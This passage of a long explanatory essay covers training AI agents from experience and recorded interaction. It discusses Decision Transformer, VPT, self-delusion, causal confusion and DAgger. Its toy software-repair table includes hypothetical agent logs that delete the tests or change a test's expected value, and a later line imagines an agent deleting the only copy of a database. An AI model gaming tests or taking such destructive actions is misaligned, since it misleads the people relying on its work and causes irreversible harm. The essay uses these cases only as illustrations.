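where E is the average over the model's attempts. The difficulty with the reward-based version is finding anything worth rewarding. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, a model that picks at random has about one chance in 10⁴⁶ of producing a particular ten-token answer. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols, such as logic games, and moving gradually towards natural language. They would also keep facts in an external memory and let the reasoning network see only a little text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

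They support the proposal with three experiments. One tested six language models on simple programs in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and worked examples in the prompt. The models averaged about 12% in Brainf**k and 29% in Befunge. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining, did far better than the others in Brainf**k. It copied a five-character input 95% of the time, while no other model exceeded 9%. They take this as a sign of what reinforcement learning can add. But o1 had no such lead in Befunge, where, with ten examples, it printed two-letter words 93% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and all were pretrained on text, so the comparison cannot show how a model without pretraining would perform.

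The experiment closest to the proposal used Go on a small 9 × 9 board. Comparing AlphaGo with AlphaZero directly is difficult because DeepMind changed the network and other parts of the method as well. Han and colleagues trained one agent by reinforcement learning from scratch and others on the games of 100 top players, followed in some cases by reinforcement learning. As is common with language models, this later stage included a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy:

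objective = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the policy after imitation, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent trained from scratch won every game against the agent trained only by imitation. It won 66% of games against the agent trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning when β was 0.1, and 92% when β was 0.5.

Since the gap grew with the penalty, much of it may come from the penalty rather than from the human games. The authors expect that both methods would reach the same policy without the penalty, given unlimited training. They argue that language models need the penalty anyway, because without it they drift into gibberish that scores well. The finding is therefore relevant to language models, but it concerns how closely developers keep a model to its starting point.

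The third experiment asked a small language model, Qwen 1.5B, which of four vectors was at right angles to a given one. The untuned model got 89% of the test questions right. Reinforcement learning raised this to 93%, but fine-tuning on bare answers first lowered it to 80%, despite a perfect score on the training questions. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer immediately, so it no longer produced any reasoning steps for the rewards to strengthen. This is a reason to be wary of training on bare answers, but only weak evidence against pretraining, because the most successful version also started from a model pretrained on text.

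### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied to Sutton's interview on 1 October 2025 in an essay, *Animals vs Ghosts*, as *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* recounts. Karpathy thinks learning from nothing is the wrong comparison, because animals don't do it. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it could hardly learn by trying random muscle movements. Evolution has already supplied most of that ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can train models on a great many documents from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," Karpathy wrote in the text that MarketNews reposted. It gives billions of parameters a reasonable starting point for reinforcement learning.

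Random commands would never repair the page count, but a pretrained model already knows what a test is and how to open a file, so some of its attempts will succeed and rewards can strengthen them. Han and colleagues need their artificial tasks to provide this starting ability, and they say it is still an open question whether skills from logic games would transfer to language.

The analogy has a weakness, though, because consequences shaped a zebra's instincts even though the zebra did not experience them itself. Evolution kept the animals whose actions worked, whereas pretraining keeps whatever predicts the text. Karpathy's argument is strong evidence that agents need a good starting point, but it doesn't show that text provides the right one. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), Karpathy also concedes that Sutton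 has a point. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) advises researchers to rely on methods that improve with more computation instead of building in human knowledge. Language models depend on human choices at every stage, and Karpathy suspects that the field spends too much effort refining them and too little exploring alternatives.

Sutton's position in 2026 is moderate. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and called language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence. Researchers still disagree about how much of an agent's ability has to come after pretraining, but only Han and colleagues argue for removing pretraining altogether.

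### Predictions and the companies behind them

Results support the case for experience in domains such as board games and formal proofs, where a computer can run the environment with little computation and score outcomes exactly. Elsewhere, the case rests mostly on predictions. Silver and Sutton expect data from experience to dwarf human data, and they expect signals such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels to guide agents as winning does in Go. They say progress from human data is demonstrably slowing but give no measurements. Both have founded companies to pursue these ideas.

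Sutton and Javed launched Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. They plan an agent that learns continually from a single stream of experience, without storing or replaying data, as BetaKit reported in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026). The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one new example damages what a network already knows. Sutton's remedy begins by giving every weight its own step size:

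wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where L is the error on the new example and αᵢ controls how far weight wᵢ moves. The system learns the step sizes too, and keeps most of them tiny so that old knowledge stays in place. The other part of the remedy is to keep adding new units with random weights and let training sort out the useful ones. Sutton and colleagues published a version of this, called continual backprop, in *Nature*. He told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable", but combining the two parts well is still work for the next couple of years. Javed doubts that the methods would work on existing language models, which would have to train again from scratch.

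The agent is also supposed to invent its own abstractions. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton describes an agent that constructs a feature of its experience and then sets itself a task based on that feature. The lab's long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware, since holding that many parameters in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton reasons that computers improve a hundredfold in five to ten years, so running the agent on 2,000 watts today would be enough to reach the target in that time. At his assumed rate of one doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold gain takes the full ten years.

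Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has a much larger budget. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Three of its six new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM" and says it will train its planned systems, "superlearners", on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

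## The case for training on recorded interaction

Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence plan to replace much of the way language models learn. A less drastic option is to keep next-token prediction and change the data. A transformer that can continue a blog post can also continue a log of commands and outputs, so on this view the problem is the training data, not the method. Ordinary pretraining data contains almost no agent interactions because people publish their conclusions but rarely the work behind them.

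Training on such records requires a way to learn from logs of mixed quality, because most real logs, like the one from the page-count repair, contain mistakes that a model should not copy.

### Asking for a good result

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, proposed labelling every step of a record with how well things went afterwards. The label is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

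R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A record then becomes a sequence of triples that a transformer can read like a sentence:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

In training, the model reads the sequence up to and including state sₜ and predicts the action aₜ. The record already contains the later rewards, so computing the labels only requires adding them up.

Suppose each command in a software repair earns a reward of −1 until the tests pass. A step with eight commands still to go has a return-to-go of −8, and a step with three to go has −3. The model learns which actions tend to come before many more commands and which come before a quick finish. At test time, the user chooses the first return-to-go as a target. A target of −3 prompts the model to predict the kind of action that, in the records, came three commands before success. After the agent acts and receives a reward of −1, the software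 subtracts this from the target, which becomes −2, and the model predicts the next action.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what this procedure learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the policy that produced the records and g is the requested return. The model starts from what agents in the records usually did in state s, then gives more weight to the actions that more often led to g. Requesting a high return therefore selects the good behaviour in the records.

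Training on recorded interaction can work even when nearly all the records show failure. In the Key-to-Door task, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door only if it picked up a key two rooms earlier. Chen and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 records of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. The Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for conservative Q-learning, a standard method of offline reinforcement learning, and 1.6% for cloning all the records.

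However, cloning only the successful records did just as well, at 95.1%. On eight datasets of simulated robot movement, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and cloning the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. The return labels made more difference when data was scarce. With 1% of a large set of Atari records, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 at Breakout, where a professional player scores 100, and cloning the best tenth scored 28.5. Discarding 90% of a small dataset leaves too little to learn from, while return labels let the model learn from weak records without imitating their results.

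### Two paths that cross

Picking out good records is not the same as building a better plan from parts of bad ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show the difference with a small example, which translates easily into software. Suppose a repair scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and an agent has three logs to learn from:

| Log | Starting point | First action | Situation reached | Second action | Score |
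|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New copy, tests won't start | Install a missing package | Tests run, one fails | Change the expected value | 0 |
| 2 | Configured copy | Run the tests | Tests run, one fails | Round the division up | 1 |
| 3 | New copy, tests won't start | Delete the tests | No tests left | Stop | 0 |

Logs 1 and 2 reach the same point, where the tests run and one fails. The best plan for a new copy is to follow the first half of log 1 and then the second half of log 2, a sequence nobody has recorded.

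Many methods of offline reinforcement learning find this plan by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. The value Q of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

At the crossing, rounding up is worth 1 and changing the expected value is worth 0. The best available value there is 1, so installing the package is worth 0 + 1 = 1. Deleting the tests is worth 0, so the agent installs the package and then rounds up.

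Return-conditioned imitation has no such step. Both logs that start from a new copy scored 0, so no log pairs that state with a return of 1. If we request a return of 1 from that state, the formula gives 0 divided by 0. If we request 0, installing the package and deleting the tests are equally likely.

A neural network might still guess well for a combination it was not trained on. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that had to get around a wall. When every recording from the starting area led towards the crossing, a method that used only the current state and the requested return did almost as well as dynamic programming. The Decision Transformer, which also reads the history, failed completely. No recording with that history had turned towards the goal. When they added recordings that set off in the wrong direction, the simpler method failed too, and one of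 the dynamic programming methods struggled. A language-model agent also reads its whole history, so it might have the same problem, although a pretrained model may be better at recognising that two different histories lead to the same situation.

Return-conditioning can also favor lucky actions over better ones. For example, one action might always earn 0.9, while another earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. A model trained on records of both and asked for a return of 1 will always choose the second action, because only that action ever produced a 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return-conditioning comes close to the best policy if the environment is nearly deterministic, the records include the requested return, and the user knows which return to request. Software environments are often nearly deterministic. The second condition is harder to meet for long tasks,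 because the records must contain whole successes, whereas dynamic programming only needs each useful step to appear somewhere in the records.

Dynamic programming also has weaknesses. It can do badly when the reward comes only at the end of a task, as it usually does for coding agents. When Chen and colleagues moved all the rewards in a simulated hopping task to the final step, conservative Q-learning's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. Researchers have since tried to combine the two approaches. For instance, *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) adds an estimate of the probability of reaching a goal and has the model maximise it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the inability to join paths the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

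### Records of many tasks and of learning itself

Other researchers have also trained models to read a history and predict the next action, but with different kinds of history. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Zolna and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single model, Gato, on records from Atari games, simulated worlds and a real robot arm, along with images and text. The control records covered 596 tasks and about 63 million episodes, or 1.5 trillion tokens. Most of these records came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. Gato, which had 1.2 billion parameters, reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

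Gato was trained mostly on good episodes, without return labels. A quarter of its training sequences began with part of another episode of the same task, which the model could use as a demonstration to identify the task and how to behave. Its performance on 604 tasks is good evidence that one network can hold many skills, but weaker evidence of general agency, because it had trained on those same tasks.

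A record of an expert contains little about how the expert became one. Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), where each record is the whole learning history of a reinforcement learning agent, from clumsy early episodes to competent late ones. The model learns to predict

P(aₜ | all earlier episodes, and this one up to oₜ)

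where oₜ is the latest observation. To predict an action from the middle of a history, it helps to know what the learner had already tried and what had paid off. In one test, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid. That gives only 6,561 possible tasks, and each attempt lasted 50 steps. On new combinations, the model improved from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, and it did so in fewer attempts than the algorithm that had produced its training data.

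This result complicates the claim that agents must learn from their own experience. The model learned from its own attempts at test time, but it had acquired that ability by predicting another agent's actions. This required records that showed improvement and a context long enough to span several episodes. The tasks were also tiny and closely resembled the training tasks. No comparable records exist of a programmer's progress over ten years.

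### Recovering actions from video

The internet does contain a great deal of video of people playing games and using computers. It shows what happened on the screen but usually omits the keys and mouse movements. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to recover them in *Video PreTraining* (2022), usually known as VPT. They paid contractors to play Minecraft while software recorded their inputs, and used about 2,000 hours of this to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the frames around it. Inferring a past action is easier than choosing a new one because the model can look ahead:

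inverse dynamics: P(aₜ | o₁, …, o_N)

policy: P(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

An inverse dynamics model can infer a Minecraft player's actions from video, using later frames as well as earlier ones. If a block breaks in the next few frames, for example, the player was probably holding down the mouse button. The model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with actions. A policy trained on this data by behaviour cloning learned to chop down trees and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 1,000 actions.

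After training VPT on recordings of play, the team fine-tuned it on early-game play and then used reinforcement learning. The final policy made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, so *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) overstates the result when it credits VPT with learning to mine diamonds "from passive observation alone". But reinforcement learning from random weights achieved almost nothing. The recordings supplied a starting point from which practice could work, much as Karpathy says pretraining on text does.

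*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that video frames may not show which action a person took, because different actions can produce similar outcomes. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this ambiguity by collecting videos in which players display their controller on the screen. They read the buttons with 96% accuracy, hid the controller from the model and trained it on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. When they fine-tuned the model on a game it had never seen, it completed up to 52% more tasks than a model trained from scratch on the same data, though the average gain across data sizes in one comparison was 10%.

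NitroGen's policy takes only one frame as input, because adding more brought no benefit. One frame is enough to dodge an attack but not to keep track of which doors are locked. So although the training data consists of long records, the model learned something closer to reflexes than to pursuing a goal over many steps.

The company Standard Intelligence has applied VPT's method to computer use on a far larger scale. According to *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of video. The labelling model needs frames from well after an action, because copying with a keyboard shortcut has no visible effect until the person pastes. The company then trained FDM-1 on part of the labelled video to predict the next key press or mouse movement. FDM-1 did not start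 from a language model. Its video encoder fits almost two hours of recording into a million tokens, whereas VPT had about six seconds of context.

FDM-1 can shape a gear in the 3D-modelling program Blender, and it found a bug in a mock banking app by trying many unusual states. In Standard Intelligence's internal tests, training on the inferred labels gave better results than training on the contractors' data for mouse control and for operating interfaces. For typing and verbal understanding, the model improved more slowly on inferred labels, which the company attributes to labelling errors. The company gives no results on public benchmarks, which makes FDM-1 hard to compare with agents built on language models.

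A model trained on fewer hours of play can outperform one trained on many more. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used no recordings of people in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*. They had a coding agent write small games and a scripted player for each. The script could read the exact position of every object but had to act through the keyboard and mouse. The researchers kept only its successful attempts and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the script's actions from the screen alone. With 150 hours of this data, the model completed 69.6% of a set of Minecraft tasks. The best earlier game-playing policy in the comparison completed 64.5% after about 22,000 hours of mostly human play and some reinforcement learning. VPT, which was not built to follow instructions, completed 3.5%.

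These systems started from different base models, so the gap between them can't be credited entirely to the data. But it suggests that models learn more from records that include a clear goal, exact actions and a verified result. Two of the three commercial general-purpose models in the comparison did even better than the small model at Minecraft, with 82.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 74.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored just below the small model, at 68.9%. On five games in an engine missing from the scripted data, Liu and colleagues report a score of 0.640 for their small model and 0.473 for an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

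### Who makes the records

Records of people at work are the most natural source, but someone usually has to pay for them. OpenAI paid its Minecraft players $20 an hour. At that rate, Standard Intelligence's 40,000 contractor hours would have cost $800,000, and recording 11 million hours would have cost $220 million. Skilled programmers or accountants would cost several times as much. These costs make it appealing to infer actions from existing video. They also help explain why the largest open dataset of computer use, according to Standard Intelligence, amounts to less than 20 hours of full-speed video. Screens also show passwords and private messages, so many people and employers would refuse to share recordings at any price.

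A stronger model can produce records more cheaply. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which a teacher model attempts tasks in a simulated environment and a student trains on the results. Simulations are useful because real systems are expensive to act on, may hold private data and often can't be reset after a mistake. But building simulations by hand takes a lot of work, and each covers a limited range of situations. Teacher records also don't explain how the teacher learned to act, and they can pass on an existing ability much more easily than they can create a new ability. Some teams instead write records from ordinary prose or mix real records into mid-training.

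Products generate records of interaction as people use them. A coding assistant, for example, logs its commands, their outputs and whether the user kept the change, at little extra cost. But the logs belong to companies and their customers, and they cover only tasks that people already trust the product to attempt. They also often leave unclear whether the task succeeded, since a user who closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up.

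### Robots and the limits of substitutes

The shortage of recorded interaction is worst in robotics, because the internet contains almost no records of robots at work. Developers instead use simulations, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that a person uses to imitate a robot's hand. In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine argues that these substitutes work poorly, and compares them to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but isn't good as either.

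For each substitute, someone has to decide how it corresponds to the real robot, for example which finger positions match which gripper positions. The data helps only where behaviour that works in the substitute also works on the robot. As models improve, they get better at distinguishing the substitute from the robot and can learn separate behaviour for each, so less of what they learn from the substitute transfers to the robot. Developers can hide the differences by removing information from the model's input, but that also removes information the model could have used. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement once a model has plenty of real data. One reader objected that tennis players develop most of their skill through drills, which are also substitutes for matches.

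The argument applies less to software. A person recorded at a computer uses the same keyboard and mouse commands as the agent, so nobody has to work out how the person's actions map to the agent's. For robots, Levine prefers data from deployment. The podcast Automated summarises his more recent view as collecting the right real-world data and building systems that improve in use. In the abstract of his talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he notes that most robot learning still relies on demonstrations. Jang (2026), a scientist at Nvidia writing in a personal capacity, takes nearly the opposite position in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*. Jang holds that every major advance in AI came from data that people had created in bulk, and that human experience is the only source large enough for robots.

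In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale pretraining by imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulation. He calls the field "science rich and data poor" and places it about where language models were in 2023. He cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an early sign of the change. Its pretraining included first-person video of people and records of remotely operated robots, and it could control robots on basic tasks without further training.

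Vedder doubts that more records will make robots reliable, because language models trained only by imitation were often confidently wrong and improved once they practised on problems with scored answers. People now correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to its training data, but he thinks doing this for every new task is impractical. He predicts with "a high degree of confidence" that developers will use real data to build conventional simulations, let robots practise there and transfer what they learn to the real world.

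Levine objects to using simulation, among other substitutes, in place of real records. Vedder wants to use both simulation and real records, with imitation first, so the two disagree less than Levine's criticism suggests. A simulator that gets friction or contact wrong could still teach a robot habits that fail on a real table, and Vedder's plan depends on real measurements being good enough to prevent that.

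## What goes wrong when a model learns from someone else's actions

The scripted players that Liu and colleagues used as teachers had access to the exact position of every object in a game, while the model that learned from them was given only the screen. Gaps like this are common in recorded interaction. For example, a developer may go straight to the right file because a colleague mentioned it, but the log will show only the visit to the file. A model trained on the log learns to predict the developer's actions without the information behind them, and later has to choose actions itself. This can go wrong in several ways, and more data fixes only some of them.

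### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain one of these failures with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is plays many times. A model then learns from the records, which contain the box that the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, then

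P(θ) = 1/2,  P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise

In every record, the opened box contains the prize. The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly expects the prize:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) · P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

Now the model plays by itself. It picks a box at random from its own predictions, say box 1, and that choice enters its history as the expert's would. The same calculation then gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. If the model had picked box 2, the calculation would have given a probability of 1 for box 2. The true chance is one half in both cases. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

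No record contains a frog, so the model gave this result a probability of zero. If box 1 does contain the frog, working out the prize's location requires dividing 0 by 0. A real neural network would still produce some output, but nothing in its training data indicates what that output should be.

The cause is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both the choice and the result. Here it is the location of the prize, which the expert knew and the model doesn't. Busy days played the same role in the example of the slow web page. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, write out the difference that an intervention makes, using Pearl's example of a farmer's sprinkler. A sprinkler that has been on for a long time is evidence about the season, and so about rain and slippery pavement, unless the farmer turned it on to see what would happen. With t for the season,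 d for how long the sprinkler runs, r for rain and s for slipperiness, the two cases differ by one factor:

seeing d: p(t, r, s | d) ∝ p(t) · p(d | t) · p(r | t) · p(s | r, d)

setting d: p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | r, d)

Removing the matching factor, P(a | θ), repairs the box game. The model treats its own choice as an intervention, so the choice is no longer evidence about where the prize is:

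P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2,  P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

If the model then finds a frog in box 1, it can work out that the prize is in box 2. It updates its beliefs based on the results of its actions, but not on the actions themselves. To choose an action, it can draw a location at random according to its beliefs and do what the expert would do if the prize were there. This is Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing trying new options against using ones that already seem good.

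### Losing and growing more confident

Self-delusion can survive evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues show this with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly careless expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on this expert tries arm 3. The paper's numbers imply the following changes in the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any one of the other arms:

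| Result of pulling arm 3 | Model treats its choice as evidence | Model uses only the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | Odds multiplied by 18 | Odds multiplied by 3 |
| Doesn't pay out | Odds multiplied by 2 | Odds divided by 3 |

The choice multiplies the odds by 6, because the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other. A loss should divide the odds by 3, but the deluded model also applies the factor of 6 for its own choice, so the odds double. In one of the paper's sample runs, such a model chose arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In another run it mostly chose arm 2, and in a third it found the best arm. When the model treated its own actions as interventions, it explored more in all three runs. Over the last five rounds of each run, it chose the best arm 14 times out of 15.

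A coding agent trained on developers' logs could make the same mistake. The developers usually opened the file that contained the bug, often because they knew something the logs omit. An agent that opens a file on a guess may then act as if the bug must be there and keep editing the file after each failed test.

Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu. Each time the customer corrects it, the assistant agrees that the menu has tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. Its context contains both its own sentences and the customer's, and it treats both as evidence about the menu. Current chat formats mark which words came from the model, but the labels help only if the model has been trained to treat its own words differently. Brains may have a built-in way to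 separate the effects of their own actions from other input. The motor system sends the senses a copy of each command so that they can discount the effects of a person's own movements, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a related test on ALFWorld, a simulated home that agents control through text. In each of 400 cases, a language model had to choose the better of two actions after researchers inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one into its reasoning. The original model chose correctly 2.25% of the time and followed the inserted argument 81.75% of the time. After further training in choosing between actions, it chose correctly 50.75% of the time and followed the argument 28.25% of the time. Following the argument is not quite self-delusion, because a model should give its own reasoning some weight; without written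 reasoning, the trained model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75%. But the test shows that a language model can rely heavily on a statement merely because it appears in its own reasoning, and that training can reduce this reliance.

The same error affects methods that condition a model on a good result, such as the Decision Transformer. In repair logs, success may have depended partly on how easy each bug was. If the logs don't record difficulty, conditioning on success can make the model act as if the current bug is easy. As Ortega and colleagues point out, choosing the goal is itself an action, so it should not count as evidence about the task.

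### When the delusion disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden factor behind the expert's choices. If the model can see where the prize is before it chooses, its choice adds no information, and treating the choice as evidence or as an intervention gives the same prediction. The problem also shrinks when observations quickly reveal what the expert knew. This may be why Liu and colleagues' model did so well, since a game's screen shows most of the positions that the script read directly. In software, files and error messages can reveal the cause of a bug, but rarely what a customer said on the phone.

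The networks that Lampinen and colleagues trained avoided self-delusion because their expert started with the same kind of experiments whatever the hidden causal links were, so its choice of experiment carried no information about the links. By the time the expert's actions did depend on the links, the experiments had revealed much of what there was to know about them, and the results were also in the network's input. An expert who already knew the links could have skipped the experiments and gone straight to the best action, and a network trained on that expert's records would have learned to guess the action without the evidence needed to choose it.

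Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching for cases where the expert is available during training. The model chooses an action, the expert reveals what they would have done instead, and training moves the model's prediction towards the expert's answer. The task then continues from the model's action, so the model learns what to do after its own actions.

A fixed set of logs doesn't allow this. If the model chooses box 2 where the log has box 1, the log doesn't show what would have happened next. A different log that begins with box 2 is no substitute, because in that game the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues stress that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not help. In 2021 they considered this an open problem. A solution would need assumptions about what the expert might have known, and they did not know how to build these into training.

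A model can avoid the problem more directly by practicing. If it plays the box game and trains on its own records, it finds a frog about half the time and learns that this is how often its guesses are right. Its choices cannot depend on a location it does not know, so the confounder is absent from the data. This is a strong argument that a learner needs some data from its own actions for tasks in which experts rely on hidden information.

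### Copying a side effect

Self-delusion arises when a learner sees less than the expert, but a learner can also fail because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light predicts very well whether the driver is braking in the next frame. The network can therefore make very few errors by learning to brake when the light is on.

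When the network drives, the dashboard light comes on only if the network brakes, but the network has learned to brake only when the light is on. It therefore doesn't brake when a pedestrian steps into the road. The paper's term for this failure is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. If the researchers cover the dashboard, the network has to use the road ahead, and it learns to brake for pedestrians.

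Testing the network on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the mistake, because the light predicts braking there too. The light fails as a guide to braking only when someone other than the driver controls the brake. De Haan and colleagues tested this in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well without causing it. Learners given the previous action still predicted the recordings well, but they performed worse than learners without it.

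The paper's remedy has two phases. In the first, a single network learns to imitate the expert from many different subsets of the inputs:

predicted action = f(x ⊙ g, g)

Here x is the list of inputs and g is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs the network may use. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and training picks among them at random. In the second phase, the learner finds the subset that gives the right behaviour, either by running the policies and comparing their rewards or by asking the expert about situations where the policies disagree. In the driving example, one subset would contain the light and another the pedestrian, and even a short drive could expose the policy that relies on the light. The learner still learns mostly from the recordings, and it needs practice or an expert only to choose between explanations that the recordings don't rule out.

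Detailed software logs contain many details that could mislead a model as the brake light does. For example, each entry might list the files changed since the last commit. A file appears on the list after a developer first edits it and stays there while the editing continues, so the rule "edit a file on the list" would predict most edits. But a model that followed this rule in a fresh copy of the page-count library would never make the first edit, because the list would be empty. Pretraining on text probably helps, since a model that has read about debugging already associates edits with error messages.

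### Small errors on long tasks

A learner that sees everything the expert saw and responds to the right causes will still make occasional mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much harm these can do in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in situations from the expert's records, and each bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. In an exam with 100 separate questions, an error rate of 0.01 would lose one mark on average. But in a task with many steps, an early mistake can put the agent in a situation the expert never faced. The error rate measured on the expert's records does not apply there, and the agent may get every remaining step wrong.

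For a task of T steps, a mistake at step t can therefore spoil T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

Σₜ ε · (T − t + 1) = ε · T(T + 1) / 2

This grows with the square of the length. Ross and Bagnell state the result as a simpler, slightly looser limit:

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100. A 100-step task cannot have more than 100 wrong steps, so this bound guarantees nothing. The actual number depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. If each step carries an independent 1% risk of a mistake and the agent never recovers, an average of 37 steps go wrong. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, an average of one step goes wrong. The policy is equally accurate on the expert's records in both cases.

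Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which teaches the policy to recover from its mistakes. Training starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then runs its own policy, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, including these answers, and the cycle repeats. The error rate now covers situations that the learner's own mistakes create, and the extra cost falls to about Tε, which is 1 instead of 100 in the example above.

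In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a driver trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because those laps were very similar. A coding agent could learn the same way if a senior developer, or a stronger model, reviewed its unfinished attempts and suggested the next command for each. Such reviews take far more of the expert's time than recording their normal work.

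The reduction to Tε also assumes that mistakes are reversible. In the full result, the extra cost is about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A bad edit gives a small u because the expert can undo it. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a database, even an expert may be unable to finish the task, and u can be as large as T.

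DAgger and counterfactual teaching solve different problems, though they look almost identical in practice. Ortega and colleagues note that DAgger's advantage over ordinary cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. But when the expert relies on hidden information, even a perfect predictor needs feedback on its own actions.

### Whether longer tasks need more data

For years, many researchers took the T²ε result as a reason to expect behaviour cloning to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this conclusion is often too pessimistic. The older result starts from a fixed error rate per step. They ask instead how many complete demonstrations a learner needs, and for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they find that the shortfall is at most about

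J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ R · log(|Π| / δ) / n

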